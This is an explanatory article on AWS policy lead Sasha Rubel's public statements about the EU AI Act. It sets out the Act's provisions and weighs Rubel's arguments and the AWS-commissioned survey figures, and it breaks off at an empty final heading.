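# Sasha Rubel's public views on the EU AI Act as AWS policy lead

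## Rubel's role at AWS and the law under discussion

Sasha Rubel is head of AI policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA) at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, and speaks publicly for the company on the EU AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. Rubel joined AWS in 2021 after more than a decade at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, according to Linehan in *Europe's AI problem isn't technology but policy*. The OECD's profile, *Sasha Rubel*, lists Rubel as liaison officer to the African Union and the Economic Commission for Africa from 2013 to 2018, then as coordinator of UNESCO's work on AI, digital transformation and internet governance until October 2021. Some biographies, including London Tech Week's *Sasha Rubel*, say Rubel led UNESCO's AI and digital work for over 12 years, which seems closer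 to Rubel's total time there. Brown and Katanich (2024), in *Can AI really add €600bn to Europe's economy by 2030?*, used the title "Head of AI and Machine Learning", which sounds like an engineering post, but the job is in public policy. The most recent title, from Robinson (2026) in *Q&A*, is Head of AI Policy, EMEA.

Alongside the AWS job, Rubel sits on several advisory bodies. The OECD lists Rubel as a business representative and an observer in its expert network on AI, while *Sasha Rubel*, a biography from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says "member". In January 2024 Ireland's Department of Enterprise named Rubel to the country's AI Advisory Council. The Council has 14 members and gives the Irish government expert advice on AI policy, and its first members also included a representative of OpenAI, as Business Post's *Open AI, Amazon, and legal execs to sit on state's new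 AI* reported. The department's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council* still listed Rubel in March 2026. Rubel therefore represents a company that the Act regulates while advising a government that has to apply it. The Council's advice is collective, and other members also speak for it. The law professor Deirdre Ahern presented its recommendations to an Irish parliamentary committee in June 2025 and argued for a regulatory sandbox, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Deirdre Ahern appearance at Joint Oireachtas Committee on AI*.

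### How the Act sorts AI by risk

The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a risk-based law, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. The use usually matters more than the technique. For example, the Act sets many requirements for a program that ranks job applicants but almost none for one that ranks songs for a listener, even if the two work in much the same way.

Article 5 bans some practices outright, including social scoring, AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools unless it serves a medical or safety purpose. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person.

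Most of the Act's detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is put to a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, school admissions, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, border control or the courts. AI also counts as high-risk if it is a product regulated under product-safety law, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment before sale, as many medical devices do.

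A system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task such as sorting incoming documents into categories. The provider makes that judgement and has to document it. A listed system that profiles people is always classed as high-risk.

The provider, meaning whoever puts a high-risk system on the market, must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The system must also meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before it is sold, it must undergo a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets all these requirements. For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider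 may carry out this check without an outside body.

For systems below the high-risk class, the duties mainly concern transparency. Under Article 50, people must be told they are dealing with a chatbot unless that is obvious. Providers of generative systems must add a machine-readable mark to the output, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose it. All other systems, such as spam filters, are minimal-risk and have no specific requirements, although a general provision on AI literacy in Article 4 says that staff who work with AI should understand it.

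Fines for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for most other breaches is €15 million or 3%. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts in each case.

### General-purpose models, providers and deployers

Rules based on how AI is used fit large language models badly, because one model can end up in thousands of products. EU legislators therefore wrote separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. Article 53 requires providers of these models to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

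Providers of the most capable models have further duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure computing. The provider must then also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

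The Act gives providers and deployers different duties. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional activity. Suppose a software house builds a CV-screening tool on top of another company's language model and sells it to a supermarket chain. The software house is the provider of a high-risk system and must meet the requirements listed above. The supermarket chain is the deployer and must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell its workers about the system. The developer of the language model is the provider of a general-purpose model and has the duties in Article 53.

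Under Article 25, the supermarket becomes a provider if it puts its own name on the tool, modifies it substantially or puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. A firm that fine-tunes a general-purpose model, which means training it further on the firm's own data, can also become the provider of the modified model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the indicative threshold at extra training that uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. *Navigating EU AI Act requirements for LLM fine-tuning on Amazon SageMaker AI*, an AWS guide reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, describes an open-source AWS toolkit that counts this computing for SageMaker AI users and produces records for an audit.

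### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed the deadlines for high-risk systems, giving providers of systems for the uses listed in Annex III sixteen more months and makers of regulated products another year.

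| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans in Article 5; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the uses listed in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

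AWS's guide to the Act, *Building trust in AI* (2025), dates the first bans to 1 February 2025, a day early. The correct date, given in both Article 113 of the Act and Euronews, is 2 February. The Omnibus also added a ban on "nudification" apps. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that this ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

In its AI law newsletter, *Diritto intelligente* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper warned businesses against waiting for the new dates. The firm argued that the Omnibus had "redistributed — not eliminated" the complexity of compliance, and that many organisations had yet to inventory their AI systems or settle who holds which role. The timetable also matters for interpreting Rubel's views, because no business has yet had to meet the high-risk requirements. Whatever European firms have reported about the burden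 of those requirements therefore concerns preparing for them.

### Amazon's three positions

Amazon makes AI models, sells access to other companies' models, and rents out computing power that customers use to build and run their own. The Act affects each of these businesses differently.

Amazon is a provider because it makes models. Its main model family is Nova, but it also releases others. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, describes an AWS team, Velocity Labs, that took a new open-source model from concept to public release in less than a week. If such a model is general-purpose and Amazon offers it in the EU, Amazon is responsible for the Article 53 duties. These duties are lighter for open-source models. A provider that publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free licence must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of training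 content, but it need not prepare the technical file or the information for downstream firms unless the model poses systemic risk.

The second business runs largely through Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Amazon announced in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) that customers could also run Claude, the model family of the AI developer Anthropic, inside their own data centres on AWS equipment. Under the Act, Anthropic is the provider of Claude, and a bank that builds a credit-scoring product on Claude and puts it into service under its own name is the provider of a high-risk system. The Act has no separate category for a company that, like Amazon, offers another developer's model through a cloud service. Its definition of a distributor covers AI systems, and a model alone is only a component of one. Amazon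 may still have obligations to the bank, because Article 25 requires a firm that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

Renting out computing does not by itself give Amazon a role under the Act. A customer who trains a model on AWS servers and sells it is the provider, and a customer who runs an AI system there for its own work is the deployer. The European Commission has, however, opened investigations into whether AWS and Microsoft's Azure should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for very large platforms. It called such services crucial for AI development when it opened the investigations, as Computer News Middle East (2025) reported.

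Amazon is also a deployer, like any company whose staff work with AI. But for most of what AWS sells, the heaviest duties in the Act fall on the customer. A rule that makes a hospital or a bank hesitate to use AI can therefore affect AWS's sales even where AWS has no duties under it. Sara Duffer, who wrote AWS's guide to the Act, described what the company offers to help customers understand their responsibilities. She also noted that AWS was among the first signatories of the EU's AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges made ahead of the legal deadlines.

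### Rubel's main statements

The accessible record of Rubel's public statements begins in May 2024, the week after EU governments gave the Act their final approval. It includes nothing from the negotiations between 2021 and 2023, though Rubel was already at AWS for most of that time and may well have spoken publicly. The main statements are all in English. Rubel also speaks at conferences elsewhere in Europe. For example, Waveshow's *Sasha Rubel* announced a talk in Zaragoza in April 2026 on that year's AWS survey.

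- 29 May 2024, the Irish parliament's enterprise committee. Rubel told members that regulation has to provide certainty and that the industry was considering a "watermark" against deepfakes, according to RTÉ's *Tech companies call for introduction of AI regulations*. The Irish Times' *AI boom will create unprecedented opportunities, Oireachtas committee to hear* (2024) covered the opening statement, a joint one with Amazon's head of public policy in Ireland, Ed Brophy. Rubel also spoke about small firms falling behind in AI for want of skills, as reported in the Irish Examiner's *Irish SMEs playing catch-up with AI due to skills shortage*.
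- 22 July 2024, Euronews. In the interview with Brown and Katanich, Rubel discussed three obstacles to AI adoption: uncertain regulation, missing digital skills and the gap between large and small firms.
- 2024, the technology site ITPro. Rubel explained what regulatory clarity would mean for AWS's customers. The interview survives in an undated repost, Digitpatrox's *Regulatory uncertainty is holding back AI adoption*, and its references to that year's events place it in 2024.
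- December 2025, re:Invent, AWS's yearly conference in Las Vegas. Rubel gave two interviews there, one to Linehan for Irish Tech News and one to ITPro. The latter, ITPro's *Responsibility and innovation are not opposites*, contains the fullest account of "missed use", Rubel's term for the benefits lost when people do not use a technology.
- April 2026, AI Magazine. Rubel argued that "AI development is outpacing regulatory frameworks" in AI Magazine's *The AI Interview* (2026).
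- 7 May 2026, TechInformed. Deslandes (2026), in *From UNESCO to AWS*, asked mostly about Rubel's career, and Rubel named fragmented European rules as one of three barriers for business.
- July 2026, an article under Rubel's own name, and the only item here that is not an interview or testimony. Rubel, in *Why Europe's AI future depends on simpler rules, better skills*, called regulatory complexity Europe's "most consequential bottleneck". The article appeared shortly after GITEX AI Europe, a Berlin technology fair that GITEX AI Europe's *Tech leaders send a unified signal that trust, not intelligence, will win* (2026) had scheduled for 30 June and 1 July.
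- 1 October 2026, Healthcare Digital. Rubel told Robinson that a diagnostic AI tool has to satisfy medical-device law, data-protection law and the Act all at once.

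## What Rubel says a risk-based law must make clear

Rubel's earliest recorded request to legislators was for certainty. On 29 May 2024 Amazon, Google and Microsoft appeared before the Irish parliament's enterprise committee. The committee had reported on AI in the workplace the previous October and found that it needed to examine AI's effects further, according to the official record of an earlier session, the Oireachtas' *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Businesses* (2024). None of the three companies opposed regulation. Kieran McCorry of Microsoft said that legislators and regulators should set the "guard rails", and Rubel said that responsibility and innovation can go "hand in hand", RTÉ reported. Committee members were more worried. Louise O'Reilly of Sinn Féin raised concerns about job losses and the cost to businesses of adopting AI, and Microsoft's Jeremy Rollison conceded that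 the industry had "a big job to do", according to The Irish Times.

The companies were conceding little by accepting regulation at that point, because EU governments had approved the Act the week before. They could still influence how it would work in practice. In an opening statement that Rubel and Ed Brophy delivered on Amazon's behalf, the company named regulation, digital skills and access to technology as three problems for governments to tackle, The Irish Times reported. Business Post's *Uncertainty around future EU regulation threatens economic benefits of AI, Amazon claims* put legal uncertainty at the centre of the company's message.

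In the 2024 ITPro interview that Digitpatrox reposted, Rubel said a firm should be able to tell whether the law covers its product, what risk level the law gives to its use of AI, and how to comply with all the laws that apply at once. Rubel cited the Act, the GDPR (the EU's data-protection law) and the EU copyright directive as examples of such laws, and said that firms without an army of lawyers find the combination hard to navigate.

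To see how hard these questions are, take a small firm that sells software for ranking job applicants.

### Is the product in scope?

Most of the Act's duties concern "AI systems", so much of the law does not apply to a tool that falls outside the definition, as Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) points out. Rubel told ITPro that one of the biggest debates about the Act was how to define an AI system without also regulating "the use of everyday spreadsheets". Rubel added that many AWS customers were asking exactly what was in scope.

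Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. For explicit or implicit objectives, it infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Inference separates AI from ordinary software. Much of the rest of the definition could describe a spreadsheet, which runs on a computer, calculates results without further human help and influences decisions. Adaptation doesn't narrow the definition, because a system only "may" adapt. Under Recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". EU governments had already approved that wording in May 2024, although a recital only guides interpretation.

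The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) address the worry more directly. The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025, after Rubel's remark, and formally adopted the guidelines that July. They exclude four kinds of software, which Matheson's *EU Commission publishes guidelines on definition of an AI system* lists as systems for improving mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics (fixed rules of thumb) and simple prediction. Ordinary spreadsheets, though not those with a built-in AI assistant, count as basic data processing. Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI System?* gives Excel formulas and database queries that sort or filter data as examples of excluded tools, and Privacy World's *The Reality of What an AI System Is* (2025) also mentions manually programmed scripts.

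So if the small firm's product adds three points for a degree and one for each year of experience, and a person chose those numbers, it is not an AI system. A neural network trained on past hiring decisions clearly is one.

The difficult cases lie between these two. Suppose the firm uses logistic regression, a simple and long-established statistical method, to work out from past hiring decisions how many points a degree should earn, then puts those numbers into a spreadsheet. The result looks like the first product, but no person chose the numbers. The guidelines count supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, as an AI technique, and this product fits that description. But they exclude systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". According to Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes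 guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, the reason is that such systems can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. It is unclear whether that exclusion covers a regression that ranks people. If it does, the firm has no duties under the Act for this product; otherwise, it probably has all the duties of a high-risk provider.

Rules written by people raise a similar problem. The guidelines treat early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI because they reason from knowledge that doctors encoded, and they list sorting, searching and matching among the operations such systems may use. A script that sorts applicants by rules its author wrote is not AI. The guidelines do not specify how elaborate human-written rules must be before applying them counts as inference.

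The Commission's guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Linklaters' *AI know it when AI see it* notes that they do not attempt an exhaustive list, and the Commission plans to revise them as new cases arise, according to the European Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*. This looseness is partly deliberate, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12* shows that legislators wanted a definition clear enough for legal certainty and flexible enough to keep up with the technology. Rubel also wants both, and complains that AI develops faster than the rules. But each revision that keeps the rules current may also change the answer a firm has already relied on. Ronan Davy, a lawyer at Anthropic, was more relaxed, saying at a 2025 conference that "there is going to be ambiguity, and that's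 OK", as IAPP's *Developers prepare for uncertainty, look to prior regulations* reported. Davy expected case law and industry standards to settle many questions over time. A large AI developer can wait for that more easily than a firm with one product.

Rubel has since concentrated in interviews on how laws overlap, and seems to have dropped the spreadsheet example. Overlap is the stronger complaint, because the guidelines have largely resolved the worry about everyday spreadsheets. Only a fairly narrow range of simple statistical tools remains unclear.

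### What risk level is the use?

The risk level of software that ranks job applicants is fairly easy to determine. Annex III lists AI intended for recruitment, including tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates, so the software is presumed to be high-risk. The exception for systems that pose no significant risk might cover a tool that only copies CVs into a standard format, but not one that ranks applicants by their likely performance, because that is profiling, which rules the exception out. The firm therefore has until 2 December 2027 to meet the requirements for providers.

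Other products are harder to classify. A tool that suggests interview questions based on a candidate's CV might count as evaluating the candidate or as helping the interviewer prepare. The classification depends on what the provider intends the tool to do and how much it influences the outcome. Rubel's point about risk levels is fair for such products, where a small change in design could add or remove most of the firm's legal duties.

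### How do the laws fit together?

The GDPR applies alongside the Act but gives companies different roles. The small firm is the provider under the Act, and the employer is the deployer. Under the GDPR, the employer is normally the "controller", meaning it decides why and how to use the applicants' data. The firm is a "processor" if it only handles the data on the employer's behalf. If it also trains its next model on that data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller too and needs its own legal basis.

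The GDPR also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. This could apply to the firm's product even though a human recruiter makes the final choice. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a ranking could be an automated decision if recruiters rarely look beyond the top ten names. The Act's human oversight requirement does not settle this, because it concerns what the system allows people to do, while the GDPR question depends on what recruiters actually do.

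The firm has to read both the Act and the GDPR to learn how it may test for bias. The Act requires it to look for biases in its training data. To check whether the software ranks members of an ethnic minority lower, the firm may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR generally forbids companies to process. The Act provides an exception for detecting and correcting bias, under strict safeguards.

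The copyright directive matters less here. It lets companies copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them, unless the rights holder has opted out. This would matter to the firm if it collected text from the web to train a model. If the firm builds on another company's language model, the Article 53 copyright duties fall on that model's provider.

Rubel made a similar point about medicine in October 2026, telling Robinson that the medical-device rules, the GDPR and the Act each have their own authority and enforcement path, and that a founder can meet different interpretations in 27 countries. Rubel asked for "one coherent framework", common definitions and a clear point of contact. A single contact would spare the small firm some correspondence and perhaps some contradictory advice, but would not by itself settle when a ranking becomes a decision. Merging the laws would be difficult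 because they have different purposes. The GDPR gives applicants rights over their data, whereas most of the Act's high-risk requirements concern how companies build and supply the product, so some of the apparent duplication protects people in different ways.

AI Magazine reported in April 2026 that Rubel also wants the EU to harmonise enforcement and remove both overlapping requirements and "size-based regulatory thresholds", which in Rubel's view discourage firms from growing. Rubel did not name specific thresholds, but the Act has some that favour small firms, such as the lower limits on fines. The amended *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu now defines "small mid-cap" enterprises as well as small and medium-sized ones, so that a growing company need not lose all special treatment at once. Removing all size thresholds would mean either taking this relief away from small firms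 or extending it to every firm, including Amazon.

### Missed use and the Red Flag law

Rubel also argues that even a clear law can restrict too much. Rules against misuse discourage some good uses too, and the loss is easy to overlook. An applicant rejected by a biased program may complain, but nobody knows who would have gained from a good program that a firm never built. Rubel calls this loss "missed use" and says that trying to prevent every possible misuse by law means giving up too many benefits.

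To illustrate this, Rubel told ITPro about Britain's "Red Flag" law, the Locomotives Act 1865. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles per hour in the countryside and 2 in towns, and required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk ahead with a red flag. ITPro gives the speeds and crew correctly but misleadingly links the law to "early automobiles". In 1865 these vehicles were mostly heavy steam engines, which frightened horses and damaged roads, and Karl Benz did not patent his petrol car until 1886. Parliament dropped the general requirement for a flag in 1878, though someone still had to walk ahead. In 1896 it exempted vehicles under three tons from these rules and allowed them to travel at up to 14 miles per hour. The law could therefore have held back petrol cars for only about a decade, although it hindered steam carriages for longer.

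The history supports part of Rubel's argument. Legislators wrote rules for the machines they knew, and those rules then applied to lighter, more useful machines that nobody had foreseen. Something similar could happen with AI, and EU legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while negotiating the Act.

But the 1865 Red Flag law limited nearly every self-propelled vehicle to walking pace, regardless of risk, whereas the Act puts no specific requirements on most AI and reserves its heaviest duties for uses such as hiring and policing. A closer parallel would be an AI law that required the same checks for spam filters as for medical diagnosis.

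The Red Flag law, with its limit of 2 miles per hour, was clear but excessive, while most of Rubel's complaints about the Act concern uncertainty. Better guidance could resolve uncertainty without changing any duties, but fixing an excessive law means removing some. Uncertainty can still make a narrow law as restrictive as a broad one, because a firm that cannot tell whether the law covers it may comply anyway or give up the product.

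Even where the costs and benefits are clear, the people who bear the risks may not be the ones who benefit. With the ranking software, the employer saves time and the small firm earns money, as does AWS if the software runs on its servers. The applicants bear most of the risk of a bad ranking and usually have no say in whether the employer uses the software. A large total benefit therefore does not show that the applicants have enough protection. Counting missed use is still reasonable, and the Act itself aims to promote the uptake of AI as well as to protect rights.

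In the April 2026 interview, Rubel also advised businesses that hesitate to adopt AI that slower "doesn't always mean safer" and that speed does not always go with risk, according to AI Magazine. This is true but incomplete. A hospital that delays a good diagnostic tool may miss illnesses the tool would have caught, but testing takes time too, and a firm that releases ranking software before checking it for bias puts other people's careers at risk.

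### The comparison with Britain

Rubel also uses present-day Britain as an example, this time of a country that takes missed uses of AI seriously. In the 2024 interview, Rubel praised the UK's "very pro-innovation approach", which in Rubel's view keeps safety and responsibility central while paying attention to the benefits of AI. The UK has no general AI law and has left existing regulators to apply broad principles in their own fields.

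This may reduce missed use, but it does not obviously provide certainty. In Britain, the small firm would have no AI Act to comply with, but it would still have to work out how data-protection and equality law apply to its rankings. The software company Freshworks surveyed more than 7,000 managers and senior decision-makers in 12 countries and found that uncertainty about regulation was holding back AI in UK businesses, according to TechRadar's *Lack of clarity on AI regulation could be holding back businesses*. In 2026 the British peer Lord Holmes of Richmond called for comprehensive AI legislation. Computing's *Business and policy leaders join peers in renewed call* reported that speakers at the launch, including business leaders, said the lack of such legislation exposed company boards to legal and financial risk and was holding back responsible use of AI. Their complaint is almost the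 same as Rubel's about the EU, but they proposed more law as the remedy.

### Where trust comes from

Rubel denies that safeguards and innovation are opposites. "Responsibility builds trust, trust drives adoption, and adoption is what unlocks innovation," Rubel told Linehan in December 2025, and repeated the idea to Deslandes in May 2026. By this reasoning, if the firm tested its ranking software carefully, employers would come to trust and buy it, and wider use would lead to new products and ways of working.

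Each step is plausible but not guaranteed. An employer can't easily see how well the firm tested its software, and a careless competitor can make the same promises at a lower price. Responsible firms gain an advantage only if buyers can recognise them. Adoption doesn't always lead to innovation either. Rubel told Deslandes that many businesses still use AI only for chatbots or simple productivity gains.

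Rubel also expects governments to build trust by using AI themselves, and wrote in the July 2026 article that public-sector adoption "sends a huge signal". Public-sector use can also send a bad signal. For example, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefits fraud in a scandal that involved a risk-scoring algorithm, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

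Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs and migration, agrees that trust matters but says the Act provides the "guardrails" needed for it. He made the argument at a conference in San Francisco in April 2026, where he also denied that regulation is "the enemy of innovation", according to Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook*. He contrasted the EU's "one AI Act for 450 million people" with the differing state laws in the United States. He conceded that Europe can be slow and inflexible and could learn from America about flexibility and innovation.

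Rubel and Brunner agree more than this suggests. Rubel accepts regulation, and both think that businesses need predictable rules. They differ over what makes AI trustworthy to the people who buy it or live with its decisions. For Rubel, trust starts with companies that build safety into their products, and the law's main task is to be clear enough not to get in their way. Brunner thinks the law itself creates trust, presumably because it binds careless companies as well as careful ones. The problem of careless competitors favours Brunner's view, provided that authorities enforce the law.

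They also disagree about whether the Act has given Europe one set of rules. Brunner points to the single text, and Rubel to the 27 countries where national authorities interpret and enforce much of it. Both descriptions are accurate. The small firm mainly needs to know whether authorities in, say, Ireland and Poland will treat the same ranking software alike, and nobody can know that before the high-risk requirements apply.

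## The survey figures behind the call for simpler rules

Most of the figures Rubel cites about the Act come from *Unlocking Europe's AI Potential*, a yearly survey that the consultancy Strand Partners runs for AWS. In the July 2026 article, Rubel called the report independent and disclosed that AWS had commissioned it. AI Magazine lists the survey among the initiatives Rubel leads at AWS.

The 2026 edition covered 17,000 businesses and 17,000 citizens in 17 European countries. *‘Two-tier’ AI economy is emerging between startups and corporations* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the 2025 edition covered the EU, the UK and Switzerland. It gives a sample of 1,000 members of the public and 1,000 business leaders, which is probably the number for each country. The Act applies to British and Swiss firms only if they sell into the EU or people there use what their AI systems produce, so some respondents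 may have had no duties under it.

Several figures have changed in the retelling:

| Edition | AWS's published version | Version in Rubel's interviews and article |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Firms worried about compliance and legal uncertainty plan to invest 48% less in technologies over three years than other firms | Up to 48% less in AI |
| 2025 | 68% of businesses struggle to understand their responsibilities under the Act | 68% don't understand their obligations |
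| 2025 | Compliance takes 40% of IT spending | Many firms spend up to 40%; some spend around 40% |
| 2025 | Firms affected by uncertainty plan to invest 28% less in AI over the next year than firms that understand the rules | Up to 30% less in technology, year on year |
| 2026 | Compliance takes 42% of technology spending | The same |
| 2026 | 38% of startups would consider leaving Europe to grow | 38% of the "most innovative startups" |

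The interviewers may have made some of these changes. Brown and Katanich paraphrased the investment figures, as did ITPro, but Linehan quoted Rubel directly on the 68% and on "up to 40 percent". The line about startups is from Rubel's own article, and the change there weakens Rubel's case. Amazon's *Majority of European businesses now use AI* gives the 38% figure for startups in general and 51% for the fastest-growing ones.

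### The €600 billion and the barriers to it

The best-known figure from 2024 is that AI could add €600 billion to Europe's economy by 2030. According to Amazon's *AI adoption forecast to unleash €600 billion growth in Europe's economy*, Strand Partners had forecast the year before that adopting technology of all kinds would be worth €2.8 trillion to Europe by 2030, and the extra €600 billion raised this to €3.4 trillion. The €600 billion figure does not measure what simpler rules would add. Rubel told Brown and Katanich that Europe could reach or even pass the target if it dealt with regulatory uncertainty and the other obstacles to adoption.

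Skills shortages were more common than legal problems in the 2024 survey. A lack of digital skills affected business performance at 61% of firms, and 26% said it had stopped them adopting AI, while 21% called compliance and legal uncertainty a significant barrier to adopting digital technology. Euronews (2026) reported that when Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asked businesses why they don't use AI, a lack of technical expertise stood out among medium-sized and large companies. Rubel told Linehan in December 2025 that digital skills came first among the barriers, but put regulatory complexity first in the July 2026 article.

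### What 40% of a technology budget implies

If a firm has €100,000 a year to spend on technology, compliance at 40% takes €40,000, leaving €60,000 for computers, software, cloud services and everything else. At the 2026 figure, compliance takes €42,000. Tanuja Randery, who runs AWS in the region, gave 40% as an average and told Nolan, "Imagine if you could put that 40 euros back into technology."

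But the figure covers compliance in general, not only the Act. Amazon's 2026 announcement presents the 42% as a cost of working under "27 different regulatory frameworks", and AWS used the looser phrase "compliance-related costs" in 2025. The Act is also very unlikely to explain much of the spending, because Randery cited the 40% in February 2025, barely two weeks after the first bans began to apply, and the high-risk requirements still do not apply. Most of the money presumably goes on data protection, cybersecurity, tax and the rules of particular industries. Readers can easily miss this when the 68% and the 40% appear in one sentence, as they do in Rubel's remarks to Linehan and in Digital Watch's *EU AI Act challenges 68% of European businesses, AWS report finds*.

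It is also unclear what the firms counted as compliance, because AWS's announcements do not define it. A manager might reasonably include backups and access controls, which the firm would want even if no law required them. Few firms record compliance as a single item in their technology accounts, so many of the answers were probably rough guesses. AWS's announcements give no separate figure for the Act, but if a tenth of the €40,000 went on it, for example, repealing the whole law would save the firm only €4,000.

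Businesses' reports that compliance costs are rising are probably more reliable than their estimates of the level, since it is easier to notice that a cost is rising than to work out its share of a budget. In the 2026 survey, 81% of businesses said their compliance costs had risen over the past three years. Superintelligence's *Special Report* (2026), a newsletter's summary of the survey, adds that 80% expected further rises.

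The European Commission estimated the cost of the Act itself when it proposed the law in 2021. It expected the requirements to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000, or roughly 4% of the system's value. Checking that the system complied could cost the provider another €3,000 to €7,500, and human oversight could cost the organisation using it €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These amounts are for one high-risk system, while the 40% is a share of a firm's total technology spending, so the two can't be compared directly. Most firms do not make high-risk systems and would pay none of the provider's costs.

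The Commission's average may still be far too low for a small company. A supporting study estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year for upkeep. A large medical-device maker already has such a system, but a ten-person firm selling recruitment software probably does not. This estimate is better evidence for Rubel's point about small firms than the 40% figure, because it concerns duties in the Act.

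### Struggling to understand and not understanding

Amazon's *AI adoption outpaces early mobile phone uptake* reports that 68% of businesses "struggle to understand" their responsibilities, and Digital Watch's version says they find the Act "difficult to interpret". Rubel's phrase, "don't understand", is a stronger claim, because a business can struggle with a law and still end up understanding it. Amazon's announcement doesn't include the survey question or the possible answers, so it is safer to repeat the published wording.

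*Navigating the EU AI Act*, by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, reports that 25% of organisations surveyed were unsure whether they were providers or deployers under the Act. This is a narrower question than the one behind the 68%, and the survey had different respondents, so it does not refute that figure. But an organisation has to know its role before it can work out its duties, and three quarters of these respondents thought they knew theirs.

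The 68% also combines firms with very different obligations. A shop that uses a chatbot to draft emails has almost nothing to comply with, while a company that sells credit-scoring software has a great deal. Both could say they struggle, but only the software company faces serious consequences if it gets the law wrong. Rubel told ITPro that customers are "afraid that they don't understand the rules" and fear being fined. A page of plain guidance might be enough to remove those fears for the shop.

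### Why the investment gap does not show a cause

The 28% figure compares the planned AI spending of two groups of firms at one time. If firms that understand the rules plan to spend an average of €100,000 on AI, the uncertain ones plan to spend €72,000. Both groups might be increasing their spending, so the figure does not mean that uncertain firms are cutting theirs.

The law could have caused the gap, but so could other differences between the two groups, such as firm size. In a hypothetical sample, 100 larger firms each plan to spend €100,000 on AI and 100 smaller firms each plan to spend €50,000. Three quarters of the larger firms understand the Act, because they employ lawyers, but only a quarter of the smaller ones do. Even if no firm changes its plans because of the law, the firms that understand the Act plan to spend €87,500 on average and the others €62,500. That is 29% less, almost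 exactly the gap AWS reported.

The cause might also run the other way, since a firm about to invest heavily in AI has more reason to pay someone to explain the Act than a firm with no such plans.

In the 2024 survey, 45% of businesses already using several AI technologies named compliance and legal uncertainty as a significant barrier, compared with 21% of all businesses. Perhaps firms discover the legal problems only once they use AI seriously. That would support Rubel's claim that the problems are real, but it fits poorly with the idea that legal worries keep firms away from AI. AI use has also grown quickly while the Act has been coming into force, from 33% of businesses in the 2024 survey to 42% in 2025 and 54% in 2026, though nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the Act.

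Strand Partners could test the claim by comparing firms of the same size in the same industry or, better, by following the same firms as their understanding of the law improves. Amazon's announcements mention no such analysis. The published figures of 48% and 28% show that uncertainty is associated with lower investment. Rubel's explanation is plausible, but the surveys do not establish it.

### Startups that might leave

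Superintelligence gives the reasons why 38% of startups would consider moving abroad. Those startups mentioned better funding elsewhere (56%), faster international growth (50%), access to global markets (46%), lower operating costs (45%) and more favourable or predictable regulation (40%). Regulation was therefore the least common of the five reasons, mentioned by about 15% of all the startups. However, 65% said that clearer, more proportionate and stable regulation would persuade them to stay. This result supports Rubel's case more strongly, although few founders would object to rules described that way. Superintelligence also points out that considering a move is much easier than making one.

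### The IMF's 110%

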